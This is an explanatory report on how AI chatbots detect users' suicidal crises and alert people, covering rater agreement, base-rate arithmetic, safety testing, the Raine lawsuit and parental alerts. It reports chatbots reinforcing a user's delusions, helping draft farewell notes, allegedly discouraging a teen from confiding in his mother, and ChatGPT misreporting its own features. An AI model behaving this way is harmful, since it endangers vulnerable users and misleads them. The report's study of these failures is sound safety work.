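More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers for OpenAI and rated ChatGPT's replies. When different experts rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had flipped coins.

This limits how much a model can learn from the ratings. Suppose every reply has a correct rating, and each clinician independently finds it with probability a. Two clinicians then agree with probability

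a² + (1 − a)².

If clinicians disagree only because they make independent errors, agreement of 71% to 77% implies that each clinician's rating is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. A majority vote of three would reduce this to between 5% and 8%. But the clinicians may have disagreed because more than one reply was defensible. A vote would then hide the disagreement, and the model would learn the majority opinion as fact.

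The clinicians' disagreement also affects how to read the test results. OpenAI's automated tests scored the new GPT-5 at 91% on difficult conversations about suicide, which is higher than the clinicians' rate of agreement with each other. The tests check replies against OpenAI's own taxonomy, so a high score means that the model follows the taxonomy, but a good clinician might object to some of the replies that passed.

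Clinicians may find it easier to agree on how much danger someone is in than on what to say. Two other psychiatrists graded 20 of the posts in Krishnan and colleagues' study, and each pair among the three psychiatrists agreed on the level of at least 17 posts. Grades for the same post never differed by more than one level. This is weak evidence, since all three worked at the same hospital and 20 posts can't show much about the harder levels. If the finding holds up, developers could have reasonably consistent labels for training a detector but still lack them for training the reply.

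### Risk that builds over time

Distress often develops over many messages, and a chatbot's safeguards can weaken over the same period. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of ChatGPT's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, then give an answer that broke its safety rules after many more messages. OpenAI's classifiers also sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity.

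Anthropic's tests from late 2025 suggest that a bad conversation is hard to correct partly because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The company had newer Claude models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, many of which older models had handled poorly. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5. All three had scored at least 97% on single messages with a clear risk, so a test of isolated messages would have missed almost all of the difference between them.

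When a user starts a new chat, the chatbot may have no record of what they said before. On Monday someone might say they want to die, and on Wednesday they might ask an ordinary-looking question in a new chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries to link such conversations. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long to use it.

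OpenAI reported these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't publish the scores before or after the update, which makes the gains hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15%, which would still leave most cases unsafe, or from 60% to 90%. If it is a relative gain, ChatGPT previously gave the intended response in at most 67% of the long suicide and self-harm cases, because a higher starting point would put the new score above 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the old score was at most 50%.

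Those limits are surprisingly low, since OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations seven months earlier. The two results come from different tests, and OpenAI made both difficult on purpose. They mainly show how much a safety score depends on the choice of test cases, and neither estimates how the system performs in a typical chat.

OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors can affect later conversations. For example, if a summary attributed a friend's suicidal thoughts to the user, ChatGPT might treat innocent questions as warning signs until the summary expired.

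OpenAI compared replies in ordinary conversations with and without the summaries. Quality was broadly the same, and users had no meaningful preference. This is reassuring about everyday chats, but an average could hide a bad effect on the few users whose summaries were mistaken.

### Estimating risk and deciding when to act

A detector that follows a conversation updates its estimate of risk after every message, so the system has to decide each time whether to act or wait. Most systems act as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) separates the risk estimate from the decision to act, though in a different setting. Its system tries to predict whether an ongoing argument on the Reddit forum Change My View will end in a personal attack.

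Nine volunteers first read conversations by revealing one comment at a time, and raised an alarm if they expected a conversation to turn uncivil. In the second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6% of the conversations that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the best existing model. On average, the volunteers raised the alarm at a lower level of estimated risk than the model did, so they weren't simply more reluctant to raise it. But they tended to hold back when the tension was about to fall. Tension fell immediately after 24% of the volunteers' alarms, compared with 61% of the model's.

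Kim and colleagues built a mechanism that checks whether a conversation is likely to recover before raising an alarm. When the estimated risk passes a threshold, a language model writes ten possible next comments, and the system estimates the risk again after each one. If the estimate falls back below the threshold for at least eight of the ten, the system waits for the real next comment. Otherwise it raises the alarm.

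| Method | False alarms | Attacks predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 34.3% | 76.1% | 70.9% |
| Waiting when recovery looks likely | 26.7% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| Waiting at random | 30.2% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Higher fixed threshold | 26.7% | 66.8% | 70.0% |

The mechanism cut false alarms by 7.6 points but also missed 7.7 points more of the attacks. Much of the reduction could have come from raising the threshold. The researchers chose the higher threshold in the last row using the test answers, which a real system wouldn't have. The mechanism still predicted slightly more attacks than that threshold did at the same rate of false alarms, so the simulated replies added a little information.

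Accepting more misses in return for fewer unnecessary warnings is reasonable for a moderator of an online forum, where a missed insult and an unnecessary warning may be about equally bad. In a suicidal crisis, the extra misses would be people in danger. The mechanism also waits for another message, and someone who has decided to act may close the app without sending one. Krishnan and colleagues point out that a bereavement or heavy drinking can lead someone to act on suicidal thoughts before the next scheduled reassessment.

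A calm reply from a suicidal person would also be weaker evidence of safety than a calm reply in an argument. The message about the passwords was calm, and a simulated next message might have been a polite thank-you. The model that writes the simulations would have to predict what a suicidal person does next, and nobody has tested the mechanism for this purpose.

Waiting is less dangerous if it applies only to the stronger forms of handover. A chatbot could show a crisis number at once, then use the next few messages to decide whether to bring in a reviewer. Kim and colleagues also suggest using simulations to raise an alarm early, when the likely next messages show the situation getting rapidly worse. For a user in crisis, this may be safer than waiting, though it would cause more false alarms.

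## Missed crises, false alarms and the arithmetic of rare events

A detector that raises the alarm earlier also raises it for more people who are in no danger. Suicidal crises are rare among a chatbot's users, so even a very accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users in a given week, and 1,500 of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent. This base rate, 0.15%, is the same as OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1,350 of the true cases and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users are true cases, so the positive predictive value is about 12%.

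With a specificity of 99.9%, the detector would flag about 1,000 harmless users, and the positive predictive value would rise to about 57%. Better sensitivity would help much less. If the first detector caught all 1,500 true cases, its positive predictive value would rise only from 12% to 13%.

On a service with a billion weekly users, all these numbers are a thousand times larger. The table shows roughly how many people it would take to read the flagged conversations.

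| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged per week | 1.35 million | 1.35 million |
| Harmless users flagged per week | 9.99 million | 1.00 million |
| Reading time at five minutes a case | 945,000 hours | 196,000 hours |
| Reviewers, each reading 40 hours a week | 23,600 | 4,900 |

The real staff would have to be larger, because this estimate leaves no time for breaks, second opinions or phone calls. A second model could discard some of the false alarms before reviewers see them, but it would also discard some true cases.

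A positive predictive value of 12% can be high enough to act on. In the earlier example of emotional risk, which used invented figures, a handover was worth making even when the chance of danger was only 1%. But 12% would be a poor basis for sending the police to somebody's home.

The example counts users, while many detectors score individual messages. If a harmless user sends 50 messages a week and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the detector has a 4.9% chance of flagging that user at least once in a given week. A specificity of 99.9% per message then amounts to about 95% per user per week, and the positive predictive value in the example falls below 3%. Real false alarms probably cluster among a few users, such as crime novelists, which would make the fall in predictive value smaller. Even so, a company that publishes a specificity needs to say whether it applies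 to messages, conversations or people.

### How much a small test can show

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a detector for Sona, a mental health chatbot with human clinicians on call. The detector reads the whole transcript after each conversation. Tested on conversations that four clinical experts had labeled, it flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and 2 of 309 harmless ones, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.4%.

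With only 309 harmless conversations, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 97.7% to 99.8%. Among the million users in the example, the positive predictive value would then be between 6% and 43%, even if the detector missed nobody. A tester who wanted to be 95% sure that specificity was at least 99.9% would need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. The comparison also left out borderline conversations, where a detector probably makes most of its mistakes.

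Sona's live results show how much the positive predictive value depends on what counts as a true case. In the second phase of the study, an alert went to clinicians if a participant reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire or if the detector flagged a chat. The clinicians completed 71 structured assessments after these alerts. They found no recent suicidal thoughts or past attempt in 30, recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no current suicidal thoughts in 40, and current suicidal thoughts in one. The alerts were therefore right 58% of the time if any of these signs counts, and 1% if only current suicidal thoughts count. Most of the assessments followed questionnaire answers, so neither figure measures the chat detector alone.

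### Predicting suicide from health records

Hospitals faced the problem of rare events long before chatbots did. For decades, clinicians have used questionnaires to sort patients into high and low risk of suicide, with poor results. Researchers hoped that machine learning would do better. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. The table gives the pooled results from cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients.

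| Outcome | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.7% | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | 2.1% | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either outcome | 1.6% | 46% | 93% | 9% |

More than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide had a low-risk score. Specificity is close to 95% partly because many studies flag the riskiest 5% of patients, and the reviewers used that threshold when a study reported several. A lower threshold would have caught more cases and produced more false alarms.

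Spittal and colleagues also calculated how the same algorithm would perform in different groups. They used the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate. A flag multiplies the odds of a true case by this ratio. The pooled ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9. At a ratio of 10, the positive predictive value would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population over a year, 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in those same patients. The detector in the worked example has a ratio of 90, but most of its flags are still false alarms because true cases are so rare.

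Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are not accurate enough to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive care. They recommended that every patient treated in hospital for self-harm get an assessment of their needs, help with risk factors that can be changed, and aftercare that has been shown to work. The underlying research was weak, with only 3 of the 53 studies at low risk of bias.

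### Two reviews of the same evidence

A month later, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) published a more hopeful review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, in which they called pessimism about predicting suicide "not evidence-based". They examined 167 models, including ones built with older statistical methods. They were at least as critical of the research, rating every study that developed a model at high risk of bias. Only 14 of the models had been tested on data from outside the original study, but five of those had performed well. In outside tests, the models typically ranked patients about as accurately as models for heart and lung disease do.

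The two reviews disagree partly about what makes a model good. Both include a 2018 model by Simon and colleagues that predicts suicide in the 90 days after a mental health visit. Seyedsalehi and colleagues count it among their five successes because it ranks patients well and its risk estimates are roughly right. In Spittal and colleagues' table, the same model catches 48% of suicides, but only 0.3% of its flags are correct. Both assessments can be true, because a clinic that can make only a limited number of follow-up calls would reach more people in danger by calling the highest-ranked patients than by choosing at random, even though nearly all the patients it called would have survived without a call.

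Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that mental health services have to ration care, and that clinicians now do it by subjective judgment. This is a good argument for using a score to offer extra help, but a weaker one for using it to withhold help, since about half of the people who die will be in the low-risk group. Even the 2018 model overestimated the chance of suicide by a factor of two to four for the riskiest 0.5% of visits, which is where a service with very few places would set its threshold.

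### Noticing distress and predicting an act

The models in both reviews mostly use diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits to estimate what a patient will do over the next few months or years. A chatbot's detector usually has to notice what a user is expressing now. A user who writes that they have chosen a night to die has given direct evidence of their state, and a detector can be right about that state even if they never make an attempt. Both reviews excluded models that predicted only suicidal thoughts, so their sensitivity figure of about 45% doesn't mean that chatbots miss half of the users who disclose such thoughts.

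The arithmetic of rare events does apply to chatbots. Spittal and colleagues criticize studies that compare equal numbers of cases and healthy controls, because this makes suicide look far more common than it is. A chatbot test has the same flaw if half of its messages describe a crisis. The detector in the worked example would have a positive predictive value of 99% on such a test, compared with 12% in use.

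The health-record findings become more relevant if a company uses flags to predict suicide attempts as well as to recognize distress, for instance when deciding whose family to contact. A user's own words may be better evidence than a list of prescriptions, but nobody has shown how much better.

### How chatbots respond to test messages

Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025), in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, sent 29 chatbots a fixed series of messages that described increasing suicidal risk. According to Scienceline, 24 were mental health chatbots and 5 were general ones. None met the original standard for an adequate response, which included giving emergency contact information. Fifteen met a relaxed standard, and the other 14 were inadequate. A chatbot that recognized the danger but gave no contact information could fail this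 test, so the result doesn't measure detection alone.

A crisis feature can also appear in the wrong cases. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool with 14 short cases involving suicidal thoughts. Each had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The tool's crisis banner appeared for 4 of the cases and never for the other 10. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did.

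In one of these cases, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results. Blood tests can't show whether someone is suicidal, and a banner that disappears when a user adds irrelevant facts is a poor safeguard. All 32 replies did recommend seeing a doctor within a day or two, so the patient would have received some advice even without the banner.

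Long conversations are harder to assess than single messages. Common Sense Media researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), using teen accounts for all except Claude, which doesn't allow users under 18. All four handled explicit statements about suicide better than warning signs that emerged gradually. One tester described other symptoms of psychosis to Gemini, then told it about a tool that let only her see the future, and Gemini responded with enthusiasm. Meta AI suggested that a tester might have disordered eating, but dropped the subject when she insisted that she only had an upset stomach.

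Claude did better in a conversation about an impulsive tattoo and a sudden plan to leave school, connecting the two and repeatedly urging the tester to talk to an adult. The assessment covers many conditions but gives no error rates, so these examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The assessment also didn't test parental alerts, which a separate 2026 test covers.

Newer models have improved. The Seattle firm Mpathic tested six major models in 300 role plays written by clinicians, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but still had trouble when risk was subtle or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

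In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, reported a larger test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the latest models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but that most were still too willing to help with tasks such as a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the note, and these would pass a test that only checks for a crisis number.

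The same model can also respond differently depending on how a person reaches it. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times through each company's own website and 100 times through the interface that outside developers use. Clinicians had already rated how risky each question would be to answer. The models directly answered the riskiest questions 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% through the developer interface. A game or study app built on a company's model may therefore lack some of the protections in the company's own chatbot.

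Direct answers can be appropriate, such as telling a suicidal user how to get help, but a direct answer to the riskiest questions could be dangerous.

These studies mostly count missed or mishandled crises, and a system can do well on that measure by treating everyone as an emergency. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, whatever their level of risk. Its recommendations would have caught every emergency but would not have helped a hospital decide whom to admit.

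*Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) is more informative because it counts errors in both directions. ChatGPT recommended care that was not urgent enough in 10.0% of cases and too urgent in 7.8%. For the Chinese chatbot Doubao, the figures were 22.2% and 11.1%. In the 30 cases that called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one 12 times, Gemini 8 times and Doubao 4 times.

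### Why nobody knows the true error rate

A company can count the users it flags, but it rarely finds out what happened to them, and it almost never finds out what happened to the users it didn't flag. If a man who told the chatbot he wanted his sister to have his passwords dies, his account goes inactive, which looks the same as if he had lost interest in the chatbot.

A successful handover can look like a false alarm. Suppose a flagged user calls the crisis line, gets through the night and returns the next day with a question about his electricity bill. The company's records would show an alert followed by an ordinary conversation, just as they would if he had never been in danger. If 10 of every 100 flagged users would have attempted suicide without a handover, and the handover prevents 5 of those attempts, the records will show only 5, and a company that relied on them would think its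 detector half as accurate as it is. Retraining the detector on those records would teach it not to flag people like those the handover had helped.

The one acute case in the Sona study shows that it can be hard to tell whether an alarm was justified, even when people investigate. The participant told a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician asked a county crisis service to check on the participant, who denied any suicidal intent when the police arrived. The danger may have passed, the participant may have hidden it from the police, or the clinician may have overestimated it. A record of the police visit alone would suggest a false alarm.

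Missed cases are even harder to count. Glasner and colleagues had clinicians read the chats of participants who had reported suicidal thoughts or set off an alert, and found no missed cases of active suicidal thoughts. Nobody searched the other participants' chats in the same way, so the researchers say they can't estimate how many disclosures the detector missed. They had also told participants that an answer suggesting danger could lead to a phone call, which may have discouraged some from being honest.

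Reviewers could find missed cases by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but the sample would have to be very large. In the worked example, the detector misses 150 people among about 989,000 unflagged users, or one in 6,600. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of nearly 200,000 users to find 30 missed cases. They could find more by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold, but they would then overlook users whose messages scored far below it.

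The audit of the chatbot Ash has a similar gap. Stamatis and colleagues report that the three failures to give crisis resources in 20,000 conversations amount to 0.38% of the conversations that the auditing model flagged. They call this figure a lower bound because clinicians never read the roughly 19,000 conversations that the model did not flag. If one in a thousand of those contained a missed disclosure, the total would be 22 instead of 3.

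Stamatis and colleagues contrast their low figure with much higher failure rates on published test questions, including 11.27% for Ash on one set. They conclude that such tests provide little evidence about safety in real use. They may be right, but the figures measure different things. The audit measured whether a user got crisis resources from any part of the system, including the separate classifier. The test that produced the 11.27% figure measured how often the chatbot gave a direct answer with the classifier switched off.

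Test messages written by experts are a further problem, because experts know which signs matter and tend to include them, while a real user might leave most of them out. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), a review, found that most studies of chatbot replies used a single scripted message from researchers. Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic with anonymized patterns from real chats, which OpenAI and Anthropic supplied. This should improve the wording of the tests, but it can't show what happened to the people behind those chats.

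### Unequal errors

A detector that works well on average can fail for particular groups. Spittal and colleagues' review includes a model tested in an American Indian health service, where it caught 36.7% of self-harm cases and wrongly flagged 28.1% of other patients. A patient's chance of self-harm was 1.9% before the test and 2.5% after a flag, so the flag added almost no information. The evidence also comes mostly from North America, Europe and Australia, which produced all but 6% of the models and external tests in Seyedsalehi and colleagues' review.

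Even if a detector is equally sensitive and specific for every group, a larger share of its flags will be mistaken in groups where suicidal risk is less common. In the first phase of the Sona study, 27.1% of participants with at most a high school education reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire, compared with 6.3% of those with a postgraduate degree. If one group in the worked example had a base rate of 0.3% instead of 0.15%, the positive predictive value for that group would be 21% instead of 12%.

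Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex on ChatGPT Health's advice about how urgently to seek care. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The test was too small to rule out a real gap, since the results were compatible with an error rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than for white patients to 14 points higher.

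Where users live affects whether a referral works. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that many of the 29 chatbots gave American emergency numbers when the user hadn't named a country. Even after the user named one, only slightly more than half gave the correct local number. A detector could therefore be equally accurate in Warsaw and Chicago, while only the user in Chicago gets a working number.

There is less evidence about language. The Sona study accepted only English speakers living in the United States, so its live results don't cover users who describe a crisis in Polish or switch between two languages in one message.

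## Who is told: crisis lines, chosen contacts, parents and police

Correctly flagging a conversation may help nobody if no rule sends the flag to a person. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that this happened to their son. In the *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI, they say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The weekly number of flagged messages rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. According to his parents, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, and the family discovered ChatGPT's role only by searching his devices after his death.

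If those figures are right, a badly chosen threshold can't explain why nobody was alerted, because even a company that acted only above 90% confidence would have had 23 occasions to act. ChatGPT had no way to send an alert in April 2025. Parental controls arrived that September, and an alert for adult users the following May. When OpenAI described its safeguards in August 2025, it mentioned human review only for threats to others, while suicidal users got a supportive reply and a referral.

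The complaint also says that the last photograph Raine uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, showed his preparations for suicide but scored 0% for self-harm. His parents argue that an analysis of whole conversations would have revealed the danger. This does not establish whether OpenAI ran any such analysis at the time.

OpenAI's lawyers answered the lawsuit in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Claims Journal (2025) reported. They also said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people had ignored his requests for help. They argued that he had broken the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's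 suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using the product as it was designed to be used. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

Both sides' figures could be accurate, because a system that hands over only by referral could make more than 100 referrals without alerting anyone. Each referral left it to Raine to make contact. His parents also allege that ChatGPT advised him against confiding in his mother. If so, the chatbot was discouraging the kind of contact it recommended in its referrals.

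No court has decided who is right. Raine is now part of a joint proceeding with similar suits, under the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file new cases. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

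### Crisis lines

Most ChatGPT users in distress will still get a referral rather than another kind of handover, because they don't have to set it up beforehand. ChatGPT refers users to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. A directory is a weaker referral than a phone number because the user has to choose a service before calling. OpenAI's vice president of global policy promised in a letter to the Canadian government to expand referrals to local helplines when ChatGPT has the user's location (O'Leary, 2026).

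In August 2025, OpenAI also said it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute. This would come much closer to having a human take over than anything ChatGPT offered at the time. OpenAI warned that the network would take time, and its next steps were alerts to people the user already knew.

### A contact chosen in advance

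Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out in May 2026, lets an adult user name one other adult whom OpenAI may alert. Suppose the man who was sorting out his household accounts had chosen his sister months earlier. He would have entered her details in ChatGPT's settings, and she would have received an invitation explaining the role. She would have had a week to accept, and the feature would have become active only when she did.

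On the evening he writes that she should have all the passwords, OpenAI's automated monitoring flags the conversation as a serious safety concern. ChatGPT tells him that OpenAI may notify his sister, encourages him to contact her himself and suggests ways to begin. Meanwhile, a small team of specially trained reviewers assesses the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends his sister a short email, text message or app notification, without quotations or a transcript. OpenAI tells her that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks her to check in with him and links to advice on how to have that conversation.

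Telling the user first gives him a chance to call his chosen contact before the reviewers have finished, and a call he makes himself is probably a better start than one prompted by a warning. The drawback is that he can remove the contact in the settings at any time, including that evening.

An hour is fast for a company with as many users as ChatGPT has, but slow for someone who has already decided to act. The hour also covers only the review. If the text reaches his sister at midnight, she may not read it until seven. She won't know whether he mentioned a passing wish to be dead or a plan for that night, and if he says he's fine, the text gives her nothing to check his answer against. But she may know things that no reviewer does, such as that he gave away his dog last week.

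All of this depends on the user enrolling, and in September 2026 NPR found the feature hard to discover. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a mention of it. When the colleague who had just opened an account asked about it by voice, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app, and corrected itself only after the reporter insisted. An OpenAI spokesperson said the feature wasn't yet available in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. She said adoption was good but gave no figures.

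A crisis is a poor time to suggest naming a contact. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the steps simple but thought they could be harder for someone very upset. A contact named during a crisis also can't receive an alert until they accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

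The people who enroll are also unlikely to be the most isolated. Members of Whiteside's peer support groups, who have survived suicide attempts or live with suicidal thoughts, had asked for a feature like this in focus groups earlier in the year, but they already knew how much another person can help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. She also pointed out that a clinician helps a patient work out who would be a good contact, which a settings page can't do.

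### Alerts to parents

For users aged 13 to 17, the equivalent is a safety notification to a parent, who must first create an account and link it to the teenager's. If OpenAI's systems and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The parent can't read the conversation.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports an outside test of these alerts. OpenAI launched a package of teen protections under that name on August 18, 2026. The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

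One experiment tested what sets off an alert. The testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, linked each one to a parent account, and then played four teenagers: a 14-year-old who wanted to end her life, a 13-year-old who was cutting herself, a 17-year-old who was starving herself and a 16-year-old who was purging. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All included explicit disclosures, usually within the first few exchanges, but none of the accounts produced an alert.

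The longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a second account, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource. These also led to two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of the testing on that topic.

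The delays matter more than the low number of alerts, four for 792 serious prompts, because nobody would want a separate alert for each message. The second pair of alerts came much faster than the first, but they didn't give the times of the conversations that caused them, and they weren't repeated while the testers went on discussing the same dangers. A parent who asked about one of these alerts and was told it was about an old conversation would have had no sign that the conversation was still going on.

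Common Sense Media concluded that ChatGPT's alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one disclosure is. If that is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would not trigger an alert the first time they mention suicide.

When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It has since added this requirement to a help page. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked that long and others hadn't, and they stood by their interpretation.

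The strength of the result therefore depends on how many of the accounts were old enough, which the assessment doesn't specify. If OpenAI's system caught half of such conversations, six eligible accounts would all produce no alerts by chance less than 2% of the time, but two would do so 25% of the time. The role of account history is also uncertain, because the accounts that produced alerts had more history than those that didn't, but were also on paid plans and had probably been linked for longer. The experiment shows that an explicit disclosure on a new account can go unreported, but it can't establish why.

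Parents may well link an account on the day they become frightened for their child. By OpenAI's explanation, no alert could reach them for the first three hours, even though they would be relying on one.

Teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account get the teen version of ChatGPT without the alerts. Those who registered as adults may not get the teen version at all. OpenAI uses a model to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, chatting about locker combinations and middle-school homework. The accounts stayed on the adult version, even though ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13.

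### Missed referrals in the same test

When no alert goes out, only the chatbot's reply can direct the user to human help. For the test, psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The testers sent these prompts before and after the launch from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The table shows the share of replies that contained each element.

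| Element of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave no professional resource in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one. For suicide and self-harm, it gave one 88% of the time both before and after the launch, below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires. The share of those replies with a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Hotline share also fell for depression, from 63% to 3%, and for psychosis, from 64% to 32%, but rose for substance use, from 4% to 58%.

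The increase in replies that mention a trusted adult makes the decline seem less worrying. For many 13-year-olds, a parent in the next room is a better person to tell than a stranger on a hotline. The clinical reviewers also thought much of the advice after the launch was sound, and in some areas better than before. But a reply can name both a parent and a hotline, and a child who can't safely talk to anyone at home can use only the hotline.

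ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. Only 13% of its replies to these prompts contained one, down from nearly all before. The earlier questions often asked whether the teenager was in immediate physical danger. Without an answer to that, neither the chatbot nor a reviewer can easily tell a frightening thought from an emergency.

The new teen settings may not have caused these changes. OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between July and September, and the testers say they can't separate the two effects. They also didn't measure how consistently different testers scored the same reply. Whatever the cause, a 13-year-old using ChatGPT in September was less likely to see a hotline number than one in July.

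### Other companies

Meta alerts parents even when its reviewers can't tell what a teenager intends. OpenAI says its alerts are rare, which suggests a higher threshold, but neither company has published the numbers needed to compare them.

The protections that Google and Anthropic have described for Gemini and Claude go no further than referring users to a crisis line, which users still have to contact themselves. The mental health chatbot Sona goes further than any of these general assistants by alerting clinicians who can phone the user.

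Common Sense Media says that when it evaluated mental health apps made for teenagers, the same kinds of explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. It accepts that some difference is reasonable because ChatGPT is a much larger, global product. An app for troubled teenagers also has a far higher base rate of real crises, so fewer of its calls would be false alarms. Even so, the comparison shows that a fast alert is technically feasible and that ChatGPT's delays come from choices about staffing and thresholds.

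### When a chatbot is wrong about its own handovers

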